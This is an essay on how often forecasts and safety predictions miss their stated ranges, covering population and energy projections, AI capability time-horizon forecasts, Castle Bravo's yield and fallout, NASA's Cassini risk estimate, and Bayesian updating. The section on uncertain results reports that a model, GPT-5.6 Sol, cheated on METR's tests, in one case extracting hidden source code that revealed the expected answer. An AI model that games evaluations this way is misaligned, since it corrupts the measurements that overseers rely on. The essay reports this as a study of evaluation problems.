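Forecasters have to allow for events as well as their own errors, and their ranges have a worse record. In 1973 the United Nations published high, medium and low projections of the 1985 population of 164 countries. Shlyakhter compared these projections with the 1985 figures for 114 countries, excluding those with errors of ten standard deviations or more. The United Nations had not said how likely the actual populations were to fall within its ranges, so he assumed 68%. Assuming a higher probability would have made the forecasters look more overconfident.

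In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) studied American government projections of energy supply and demand in 1990, covering over 170 parts of the energy sector. The curve that fits these projections puts almost half of the outcomes more than two standard deviations from the central forecast. The researchers warn particularly against triangular distributions, which give no probability to anything outside the stated bounds.

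The energy projections made in 1987 were closer to the 1990 outcomes than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the outcomes fell outside them about as often. Forecasts for broad sectors of the economy, where errors might have cancelled out, were no better calibrated than forecasts for narrow ones.

Not all forecasters are overconfident. Weather forecasters are well calibrated on rain and daily temperatures, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to making many similar forecasts and quickly learning the results. Doctors also estimate their patients' chances of survival reasonably well. But financial analysts substantially overestimate how fast company earnings will grow, even though they too regularly learn the results, so feedback alone may not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

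### AI capability forecasts

Governments and developers use forecasts of AI capabilities to decide when safeguards must be ready. Many of these forecasts use the time horizon, a measure popularized by the research non-profit METR. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. Most forecasters expect the horizon to keep doubling but disagree about how quickly.

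In November 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. The revision makes a large difference to planning, because it raises the expected growth in the horizon over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to almost 6.

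AISI tested how much the 4.7-month figure depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this test measures how well the trend fits models already released, not how likely the next model is to break it. AISI also warned that its curve was not a prediction, so strictly speaking no forecast failed, but anyone who had used the curve as a forecast would have been wrong.

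Growth has also been fast where forecasters did make predictions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted in a survey how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

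Most of the growth that the experts expected by December appeared on the chart within three weeks. The forecast wasn't missed, because 3 hours and 6 minutes is still below the median. Forecasters also expect a median to be too low half the time. Part of the jump is due to timing, since the chart only changes when METR adds a model.

A clearer underestimate concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR reported on progress at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so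 the two ranges meet only at 1.3. However, they may not measure quite the same thing, and METR's public report leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that quickly become able to do very long tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares this with data from inside OpenAI. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than either the scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of human-level AI later during 2025, and two of its forecasters moved theirs earlier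 again in 2026.

TheZvi, meanwhile, considers METR's finding about Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. So two writers reached opposite conclusions in the same month about whether the scenario was too slow or too fast. They could both be right, because one looked at the speed of progress at one company and the other looked at the length of real tasks completed at a different company.

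The newer tests in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also suggest that the type of task matters. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Unless the forecaster specifies the type of task, a forecast about "AI capability" can therefore hold for coding but fail for research planning.

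### When the result is as uncertain as the forecast

AI evaluators often can't agree on a reading the way everyone at the plant could agree that the gauge read 60. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

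METR had to decide how to score those attempts, and the estimate of the 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on the choice.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose someone had forecast a horizon of 20 to 100 hours for this model. METR's estimate would be below that range if METR counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, inside it if METR discards them, and above it if METR counts them as successes. If horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

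Besides cheating, evaluators face a shortage of hard tasks. To measure how long a task a model can handle, they need tasks that it fails, and the best models now fail very few. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. AISI has the same problem, since only six of its cyber tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

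The human times are uncertain too. METR's expanded test suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's sample of human testers was small and biased. He thinks the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR shares some of this concern about what people infer from the chart. In another METR note from January 2026, one of its researchers complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

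Statistical choices also shift the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the easier range into the harder one may overestimate progress, even if every measurement so far was correct.

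An AI time horizon outside the forecast range is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than the gauge reading was against the chemists' model. A horizon inside the range also gives little reassurance, because a different scoring rule might have put it outside.

### Applying these records to safety predictions

These studies cover constants, populations and time horizons that were not chosen as a sample of safety predictions. To measure how often safety predictions miss, a researcher would need a list of predictions recorded before the results were known, including those that held and were forgotten. None of these studies includes such a list.

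There are reasons to expect safety predictions to do better. A physicist who publishes a constant wants a narrow range because it is more informative. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) discusses whether scientists should favour safety over precision when they state their uncertainty. Engineers who expect to be blamed for a burst vessel have a strong motive to choose safety, and may deliberately predict too high a pressure. Calibration studies also count misses in both directions, but only misses on the dangerous side are exceedances.

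Error ranges for safety predictions may be even less reliable than those for important constants. Other laboratories check the constants repeatedly, but some safety predictions are never tested against a result. Predictions of rare harm get little of the quick feedback that helps weather forecasters, though a few, such as reactor accident frequencies, can be compared with an operating record. Predictions about new technology are harder still, and Bailey expects that measurements at the frontier of a field will always have heavier tails.

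Another weakness of the AI record is that it is small and its parts overlap. The survey and many of the extrapolations depend on METR's chart, and Mythos Preview accounts for both the jump in the survey's measure and part of the break in AISI's trend. Counting the jump and the break as separate surprises would overstate how often forecasters are wrong. The forecasts in this record are also about ability, whereas an AI safety case may depend on safeguards that hold however able the system is.

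Shlyakhter advises widening stated ranges by a factor taken from the most relevant past data. Under a normal curve, a 95% range extends about 2 standard deviations each way. By his figures, it needs to extend 3.8 if errors behave like those in physical measurements, and his formula gives about 8 for errors like those in the population and energy forecasts.

For the vessel, the normal curve gives a 95% range of 34 to 46. Adjusting for how far past measurements missed widens this to about 28 to 52, and adjusting for past forecasts widens it to about 15 to 65. Only the last range includes a reading of 60. The chemists were predicting a reaction the plant had never run, so their estimate is more like a forecast than a measurement, though chemistry is steadier than the energy market.

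The engineers can decide about the double batch without settling which record fits best. If pressure rises in proportion to batch size, the top of their own range for the double batch is 92, safely below the design limit of 100. It is about 103 based on the measurement record and about 130 based on the forecast record. Both exceed the limit, so the engineers had reason to doubt the double batch before they ran the first batch.

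## Finding the cause of an unexpected result and what else it affects

The engineers can rule out the double batch without knowing why the gauge read 60, but they can't run the plant for long without finding out. They use the same handbook, gauges and chemistry to make predictions about other vessels, and they need to know what went wrong with this prediction to tell which of the others they should now distrust.

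### Six possible causes

Redoing the arithmetic costs almost nothing, so the engineers would start there. If the sums are right, six explanations remain.

| Possible cause | Check that would identify it | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: the model is right and the run was unusual | Repeat the run several times; the readings should cluster around 40 | Nothing |
| Faulty measurement | Fit a second gauge of a different design, or test the first against a known pressure | Every decision based on that gauge, including earlier readings that looked normal |
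| Wrong parameter | Measure the input directly, for example with a temperature probe in the gas | Every prediction that uses the same number, though the engineers can recalculate them |
| Missing mechanism | Look for products the model leaves out, and vary the suspect ingredient to see whether the excess pressure follows | Predictions for any process that uses the ingredient under similar conditions |
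| Inadequate theory | Test the theory in a simpler system, where less can go wrong | Every prediction that applies the theory under similar conditions, whoever made it |
| Use outside the model's conditions | Compare the run with the conditions in which somebody tested the model, then run it under those conditions | Predictions outside the tested conditions; those inside still stand |

Repeating the run is the first step, but it mainly shows whether the result was due to chance. A gauge that always reads 20 units too high will give 60 again, and so will a wrong temperature or an unknown reaction. To tell these causes apart, the engineers have to change one thing at a time.

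The last cause in the table casts the least doubt on other predictions. The engineers' formula treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. That works well at low pressure and less well as the gas gets denser. If the engineers had tested the formula only up to 20 units, a failure at 60 wouldn't cast doubt on anything they had tested. But they can only tell which predictions fall within the tested range if somebody recorded the tested conditions.

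An explanation also has to account for the size of the discrepancy. Suppose a probe shows that the gas reached 450 kelvin, not the 400 in the handbook. Correcting this error raises the predicted pressure only from 40 to 45, which leaves 15 units unexplained. Engineers who are relieved to have found a mistake may stop investigating at this point.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

Finding the cause takes extra checks because a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951.

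For the vessel, write T for the theory, M for the model, P for the parameters and G for the assumption that the gauge works. Ignoring chance, the prediction has this form:

If T and M and P and G are all true, the gauge will read about 40.

The gauge read 60, so at least one of T, M, P and G is false, but we can't deduce which from the reading. An engineer who wants to keep the theory can blame the gauge or, if the gauge passes its test, impure ingredients.

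In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice had to choose between questioning Newton's theory of gravity and questioning the assumption that they knew all the planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the theory and looked for another planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. Mercury strayed too, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found one. Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Astronomers had to look for the planets to learn that the same kind of explanation was right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury.

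When safety is at stake, it is harder to judge fairly whether the gauge or the theory is wrong, because an operator who blames the gauge can restart the next day but may have to stay closed for a year if the theory is blamed. Until a check rules out an assumption as the cause, other safety claims that depend on it are also in doubt, though how much less to trust them is a separate question.

### Castle Bravo's yield

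Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Up to 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the predicted yield was 4 to 8 megatons, with a best estimate of 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the best estimate.

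In this type of bomb, neutrons split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, which releases energy and very fast neutrons. The designers expected lithium-7 to be almost inert, but a fast enough neutron can split it too:

neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more fast neutrons. These neutrons split uranium in the layer around the fuel, and that fission supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

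Ord and colleagues mistakenly call the neglected process the decay of lithium-7, which is stable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about collider risks, also calls it decay, then describes a different reaction in which lithium-7 loses a neutron and becomes lithium-6. Whether the process was decay or the reaction that made the tritium affects which other predictions are in doubt. Decay would happen in any lithium-7, even on a shelf. Because the tritium reaction needs fast neutrons, the surprise mattered for other hydrogen bombs but not for lithium in general.

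It is less clear whether the designers left the reaction out or underestimated it. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) doubts that they simply ignored lithium-7, because they were already planning to test a bomb that relied on it. He thinks they must have done at least preliminary calculations. If they left the reaction out, a mechanism was missing, and they needed to look for other missing reactions. If they included it at too low a rate, the error was in a parameter, and they needed to recheck other poorly measured rates.

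Sources also differ on the predicted yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives 6 to 7 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives 5 to 6, *The Black Hole Case* gives 5, and Wellerstein gives 6 as the maximum rather than the best estimate. The actual yield was far above all of these figures.

*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), gives a much higher upper limit. It reports that on 18 February 1954, less than two weeks before the explosion, the designers sent the test's scientific leaders a maximum possible yield of about 15 megatons for safety planning. The designers didn't expect a yield that high but thought the planners should allow for it. Bravo therefore exceeded the 4 to 8 megaton range but didn't clearly exceed the range meant for safety planning.

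### Castle Bravo's fallout

Kunkle and Ristvet disagree with the many accounts that say people downwind were exposed because the planners prepared for about 6 megatons and got 15. They report that the task force running the tests based its protection of people on the maximum possible yield, and its protection of equipment on the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had aircraft positioned for a yield even higher than 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

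In their view the fallout model was wrong. Large particles fell quickly from the head of the mushroom cloud, which was 75 miles wide within ten minutes and still growing. The planners had modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that ended where the stratosphere begins, because they expected most of the radioactive debris to rise into the stratosphere and stay there until it was no longer dangerous.

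The planners had added three safety factors to this model. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These factors only changed numbers within the model, and none allowed for debris falling from the cloud's head. Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that extending the predicted danger area by about 40 miles, to allow for the wider cloud, would have put the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik inside it.

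The planners had some evidence for their model. After Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, investigators could account for only about 5% of the debris, which was consistent with the model if the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. But Wellerstein argues that Mike produced heavy fallout too, and that it went unmeasured because it blew over open sea, which would also explain the missing debris.

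Fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll, over a hundred miles away, within about five hours. Brookings reports that many islanders mistook the powder for snow, and that some played in it and ate it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the whole-body doses at 175 rad on Rongelap, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik. Evacuation began two days after the explosion. About 665 residents of the Marshall Islands and 28 Americans at a weather station on Rongerik received excessive doses. The 23 crew members of the fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* received about 300 roentgens each, and one of them died. Brookings attributes his death to radiation poisoning, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes it apparently to complications.

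The test staff were also in danger. The control bunker was supposed to be upwind, but radiation outside it reached 40 roentgens an hour, and the people inside had to wait 11 hours for rescue.

People gave three competing explanations for the fallout. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, announced that the wind had shifted. The task force replied that the important high winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Others blamed the yield or the model of the cloud.

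Three research groups reconstructed the fallout pattern, and their reconstructions all fitted the readings from the islands reasonably well, so those readings couldn't show which one was right. The Air Force group put 80% of the radioactivity in the cloud's stem. A Navy laboratory put 90% in its head, and the RAND Corporation also put most of it there. The groups disagreed mainly about fallout over the ocean, where there were few measurements.

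After Yankee, a similar explosion that May, scientists sampled a large area of sea. Of the three reconstructions, the Navy's matched the pattern best, and the Air Force's did not match it at all. In 1956, aircraft flew through the clouds of later tests and measured 5 to 10 times as much radiation in the head as in the stem. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard reference book, still printed the Air Force's map in 1977.

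The cause of the exposures affected what the planners needed to fix. If a wind shift had caused them, better weather forecasts would have been the remedy. If debris was falling from the cloud's head, every large explosion at ground level threatened a much wider area, even with a perfect forecast.

Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the islands even if Bravo had given its expected yield. They cite Union, a later test of about 7 megatons, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. Their figures for Rongelap also suggest that yield was a poor predictor of fallout. Koon, at 0.11 megatons, left a dose of 6 roentgens there, while Yankee, at 13.5 megatons, left 1.7. One likely reason is that Koon exploded on land and Yankee on a barge. Land explosions throw up more of the large particles that fall quickly.

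That supports their view that a smaller Bravo would have contaminated the islands, but it doesn't show that the doses would have been as high. Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the two men wrote partly to answer critics of the task force. They also report that, despite the policy they describe, the fallout forecast started from the cloud expected at the design yield, not at the maximum. Wellerstein, who has read parts of their history, calls the disaster "utterly avoidable", even given the uncertainty about yield and weather.

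### Whether later predictions improved

The task force tested five more bombs that spring. The designers revised their predictions after Bravo, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive lists both versions. The table gives the best estimates in test order, in megatons, with their ranges in brackets.

| Test | Prediction before Bravo | Prediction after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
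| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | none for this bomb | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Only one of the four earlier ranges, Nectar's, contained the actual yield, while four of the five revised ranges did. But the designers had also made the ranges wider, so they were more likely to contain the yield even if the predictions were no more accurate. Union's revised range was 1 to 18 megatons, so its top was 18 times its bottom, up from 6 times in the earlier range.

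The designers' new best estimates were more accurate than the originals for two bombs and less accurate for two others. Romeo's yield was almost three times the original estimate and 1.4 times the new one. Union's new estimate was a range that included the actual yield. The designers also raised their estimates for Koon, which then produced about a tenth of the original estimate, and for Nectar, whose original estimate had been within about 6% of the actual yield.

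The error about lithium-7 affected Romeo most, because lithium-7 made up over 90% of the lithium in its fuel. Raising Romeo's yield estimate made sense, and *The Black Hole Case* attributes Romeo's overshoot to the same wrong assumptions as Bravo's. Nectar got 80% of its energy from fission and used a lower-risk design, so there was less reason to raise its estimate.

This explanation fits Union less well. Its lithium was 95% lithium-6, leaving very little lithium-7, yet its yield was above the top of its original range. Either the designers had also underestimated something else, or the original range was too narrow. Lithium-7 was a real cause of Bravo's high yield, but it didn't necessarily explain every low prediction.

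Koon failed for a different reason. Its first stage reportedly sent out neutrons that heated the second stage too early, so the fuel compressed poorly and fusion supplied only 10 of the bomb's 110 kilotons. The task force then cancelled the test of another bomb, Ramrod. Ramrod used a different fuel but had a related design, so the flaw in Koon was a reason to doubt it too.

The task force also enlarged the exclusion zone to a circle 850 miles across, about eleven times the area of the old zone. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the old zone was meant to keep foreign observers away, not to protect people from fallout. The task force fired the remaining tests by radio from a ship because the bunker was no longer usable.

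### The shared-premise test

The Castle tests suggest that, in general, an unexpected result matters to a safety claim to the extent that the claim shares assumptions with the failed prediction. An assessor lists the prediction's assumptions and crosses off those that the checks have ruled out as the cause. For each one that remains, the assessor asks whether the safety claim also depends on it, and how much the claim would change if that assumption were false.

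Suppose a second vessel at the plant holds different ingredients, but the engineers took its peak temperature from the same handbook. They need to redo the second vessel's safety case if the handbook is wrong, but not if an unknown reaction caused the reading of 60. Until they know the cause, they have to treat both vessels as suspect, so finding it can also remove doubts about other safety cases. Similarly, if a collider produced a liquid where physicists expected a gas, they would need to check whether the safety argument assumed a gas.

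Two NASA spacecraft show how the test works across systems. In August 1999 the Cassini probe, carrying 72 pounds of plutonium on its way to Saturn, swung past the Earth to gain speed. NASA planned for it to pass within 500 miles of the surface. Critics feared that an error would make the probe burn up in the atmosphere and spread plutonium, which causes cancer when inhaled. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, calculates from NASA's assessment that such an accident would have caused about 5,000 deaths. Critics' estimates ranged from 200,000 to 40 million.

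NASA put the chance of this accident at less than one in a million. Within that estimate, it put the chance of a navigation design error causing the accident at 7 in 10 billion, and of a software error causing it at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere because of the mix-up between imperial and metric units. Johnson points out that this was the kind of failure NASA had treated as negligible for Cassini.

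Both missions depended on people catching navigation and software errors before they put a spacecraft on a dangerous path. The orbiter's loss showed that people could miss such an error. The loss had no bearing on NASA's estimate of the risk of a launch accident, or on its claim that the plutonium's casing would survive one, because neither depended on steering a spacecraft past a planet.

Even the claims about navigation differed. The orbiter was supposed to fly close to Mars, so a modest error was enough to destroy it. For Cassini to hit the Earth, an error would have had to push it towards the planet by the right amount and go uncorrected. Suppose one mission in a thousand is sent off course by an uncaught software error. NASA's figure of 3 in a trillion could then be right only if about 3 in a billion of those errors caused a collision with the Earth. That number might be defensible,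 but the defence would need an argument about the probe's path as well as the quality of the software.

The effect of the units error on the overall estimate depends on whether it is counted as a software error or a navigation design error. The estimate for software errors would have to be over 300,000 times too low for software alone to bring the risk to one in a million. The estimate for navigation design errors would have to be only about 1,400 times too low to do the same. NASA's total will therefore seem more robust to an assessor who counts the units error as a software error.

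Johnson imagines that if the orbiter had failed before Cassini's flyby, NASA might have felt pressure to re-evaluate its use of plutonium power. By the shared-premise test, that pressure would have been justified for Cassini and any later probe due to swing past the Earth. The case for it would have been much weaker for the rover Curiosity, which also carried plutonium but flew to Mars without returning past the Earth.

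The test leaves only the breadth of a premise's description to judgement, and that choice determines how many other claims the result affects. Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 was nearly inert, and few claims outside weapon design depend on that. More broadly, they assumed that they knew which reactions mattered, and almost every technical safety case makes a similar assumption.

Once investigators have confirmed a specific cause, the narrow premise should usually count for most. The broad premise matters more when predictions keep failing for unrelated reasons. Within six weeks, the Castle programme had misjudged the lithium in Bravo's fuel, the source of Bravo's fallout and the compression of Koon's second stage. Correcting any one of these errors would not have corrected the others. Together they were a reason to doubt the programme's next prediction, even if it had nothing specific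 in common with the ones that failed.

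## How much an unexpected result should lower confidence

After Koon failed, a planner in the Castle programme had good reason to trust the next prediction less, but still had to decide how much less. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, from three numbers: how likely the argument was to be flawed before the result was known, how likely the result was if the argument is sound, and how likely it was if the argument is flawed. The last is usually the hardest to find.

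### Updating on an exceedance

In the worked example from Ord and colleagues, an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, so the overall risk is about one in a million. Suppose a measurement that depends on the same argument now exceeds its stated range. That result had a one in a thousand chance if the argument is sound and a one in ten chance if it is flawed.

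Imagine a million arguments of this quality, each with one measurement to test it. A thousand are flawed, and 100 of those produce an exceedance. The other 999,000 are sound, and 999 of those produce one by chance. Of the 1,099 arguments with an exceedance, 100 are flawed, or about 9%. Bayes' rule does the same count with probabilities:

P(¬A|E) = P(E|¬A) × P(¬A) / [P(E|¬A) × P(¬A) + P(E|A) × P(A)]

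The unexpectedly high result has raised the chance of a flaw from 0.1% to about 9%. If a flaw still carries a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall risk has risen from one in a million to about 90 in a million.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the result if the argument is flawed, divided by its probability if the argument is sound. Here it is 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100. Suppose instead that the result had a 50% chance under a flawed argument and a 5% chance under a sound one. The result would be five times as probable under a flawed argument as before, but the ratio would be only 10, and the chance of a flaw would rise only to about 1%. Engineers who ask whether a flaw would explain the result, but not how often the result would occur if the argument were sound, will overreact.

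| Chance of exceedance if sound | Chance if flawed | Chance of a flaw before | Chance of a flaw after | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 9% | 9 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 9% | 9 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 34% | 34 in 100,000 |

When people are known to state ranges that are too narrow, even their sound predictions often miss, so an unexpected result is weaker evidence of a flaw. But people who misjudge their errors may well have misjudged other things, so an assessor who knows their record should have trusted the argument less from the start. An assessor who starts with 1% doubt instead of 0.1% already puts the risk at one in 100,000 before anyone reads the gauge. The weaker evidence then raises that doubt to 9%, as the stronger evidence did from 0.1%.

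The chance of an exceedance when the safety argument is sound has to include mundane causes, such as a faulty gauge. By the bell curve alone, the vessel's reading of 60 had less than a one in a billion chance, which would make the likelihood ratio enormous. But if gauges of that type read far too high once in 500 runs, such readings would occur at least that often when the argument is sound. The likelihood ratio then can't be more than 500, even if a flaw in the argument would make the reading certain.

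The result may also change the probability of a burst if the argument is flawed. Before the run, a flaw in the chemists' reasoning could have meant a pressure above or below 40. A reading of 60 makes it much more likely that a flaw means higher pressure, which raises the probability of a burst. If the probability of a burst given a flaw rises tenfold, to 1%, the first row's risk becomes 9 in 10,000.

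A second, independent result above the expected range, with a likelihood ratio of 100, would raise the chance of a flaw from 9% to 91%. Reading the same gauge again the next morning would add very little evidence, since a broken gauge would give both readings.

### When nobody can specify the alternative

These calculations need the probability of the exceedance if the argument is flawed. Assuming only that "the argument is wrong" doesn't provide that probability, because it covers every possible mistake, and different mistakes lead to different expected results. In the vessel example, the expected result would be 60 if a spreadsheet row was missing and 45 if the gas temperature was 450 kelvin. There is no particular result to expect from a mistake that nobody has thought of.

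Suppose the engineers believe that a flaw, if there is one, has a 50% chance of being a wrong temperature, a 30% chance of being a spreadsheet error and a 20% chance of being something they haven't imagined. They think a wrong temperature would give a reading near 60 one time in ten, and a spreadsheet error one time in twenty. Together, these add 6.5 percentage points to the probability of the reading if there is a flaw. An unimagined flaw could add between 0 and 20 points, so the total lies between 6.5% and 26.5%. With the other numbers from the first row of the table, the chance of a flaw ends up between 6% and 21%, though this range depends on the 20% figure, which the engineers also made up.

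The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence already supported them as well as the accepted ones. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. If today's scientists are no better at thinking of alternatives, a flaw nobody has thought of deserves a substantial share of the probability. The argument is more persuasive for new physics than for pressure vessels, because engineers have seen many vessels fail and know most of the causes. In both cases, the argument doesn't help predict what gauge reading such a flaw would produce.

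However, one result can raise doubt only so far, because no probability can exceed 100%. If every possible flaw were certain to produce the exceedance, the chance of a flaw would rise to 50% in the first row and 2% in the second. An assessor can therefore calculate the most doubt that one result justifies without listing the possible flaws, as long as they trust their initial estimate of the chance of a flaw and their estimate of how often results exceed the expected range when the argument is sound.

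Often the engineers think of the right explanation only after they have seen the reading. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, notes that orthodox Bayesian theory has no answer to a completely new possibility, because it treats all learning as an update of beliefs that people already held. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory of growing awareness to fill the gap. In the rule that Karni and Vierø propose, the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities stay the same when a new one appears:

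new P(F) / new P(G) = old P(F) / old P(G)

For example, suppose the engineers have considered only a wrong temperature (60%) and a spreadsheet error (40%) when a chemist suggests that rust on the vessel's wall speeds up a side reaction. If they give the rust a 50% chance, the other two fall to 30% and 20%, still in the ratio of three to two. But the rule would also allow 1% or 99% for the rust, so the engineers still have to choose the number they most need. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not fully determine the revised probabilities.

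Even the fixed ratio is open to dispute. Suppose the new idea is that the supplier has switched to a cheaper grade of ingredient. That would be a reason to distrust the handbook temperature but not the spreadsheet, so the ratio should change. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask how far the Bayesian practice of leaving unaffected beliefs unchanged applies when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. According to the abstract of a Stockholm University talk on their joint work, they reject keeping the old ratios as a general rule and defend a more restricted principle.

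A reading of 60 also both prompts the engineers to think of new causes and provides evidence about them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) treats these as separate steps. The old probability ratios stay the same only if the evidence rules nothing out, and a surprising gauge reading usually rules out a good deal. Schipper (2025) goes further and allows people to abandon their original probabilities altogether when a new possibility makes another set more credible. That may be the most realistic description of engineers whose model has just failed badly.

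A new explanation can also be tailored to fit the reading, because whoever proposes it already knows the result. For example, someone could propose a side reaction that produces exactly 20 extra units of pressure. Many other explanations would fit equally well, so each should be given a low probability until it correctly predicts something the engineers have not yet measured.

In 1980, the statistician George Box described a way to check a model without comparing it to rival hypotheses. The analyst works out the full spread of results that the model predicts, including uncertainty about its inputs, and then calculates how often the model would produce a result at least as improbable as the actual one. For the vessel, suppose uncertain inputs contribute a standard deviation of 2.4 and variation between runs contributes 1.8, giving a combined standard deviation of √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3. A reading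 of 47 is then 2.3 standard deviations from the prediction, and the model would produce a reading at least that far from it in either direction about 2% of the time.

That 2% is not the probability that the model is right. To calculate that, the engineers would have to use Bayes' rule and specify what else might be true. But they can do the check on the day of the run and use it to decide when to start looking for alternatives. Once they have a specific alternative, such as a gas temperature of 600 kelvin, they can use Bayes' rule to compare it with the original model.

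### False alarms among many measurements

A large plant may monitor a thousand quantities. Suppose each has a 99% range, which here means that a sound prediction has a 1% chance of an exceedance. Even if every prediction is sound, about ten quantities will exceed their ranges by chance. The chance of no exceedances is less than one in 20,000, so a manager who sees none reported should wonder whether the ranges are too wide or somebody is leaving some out.

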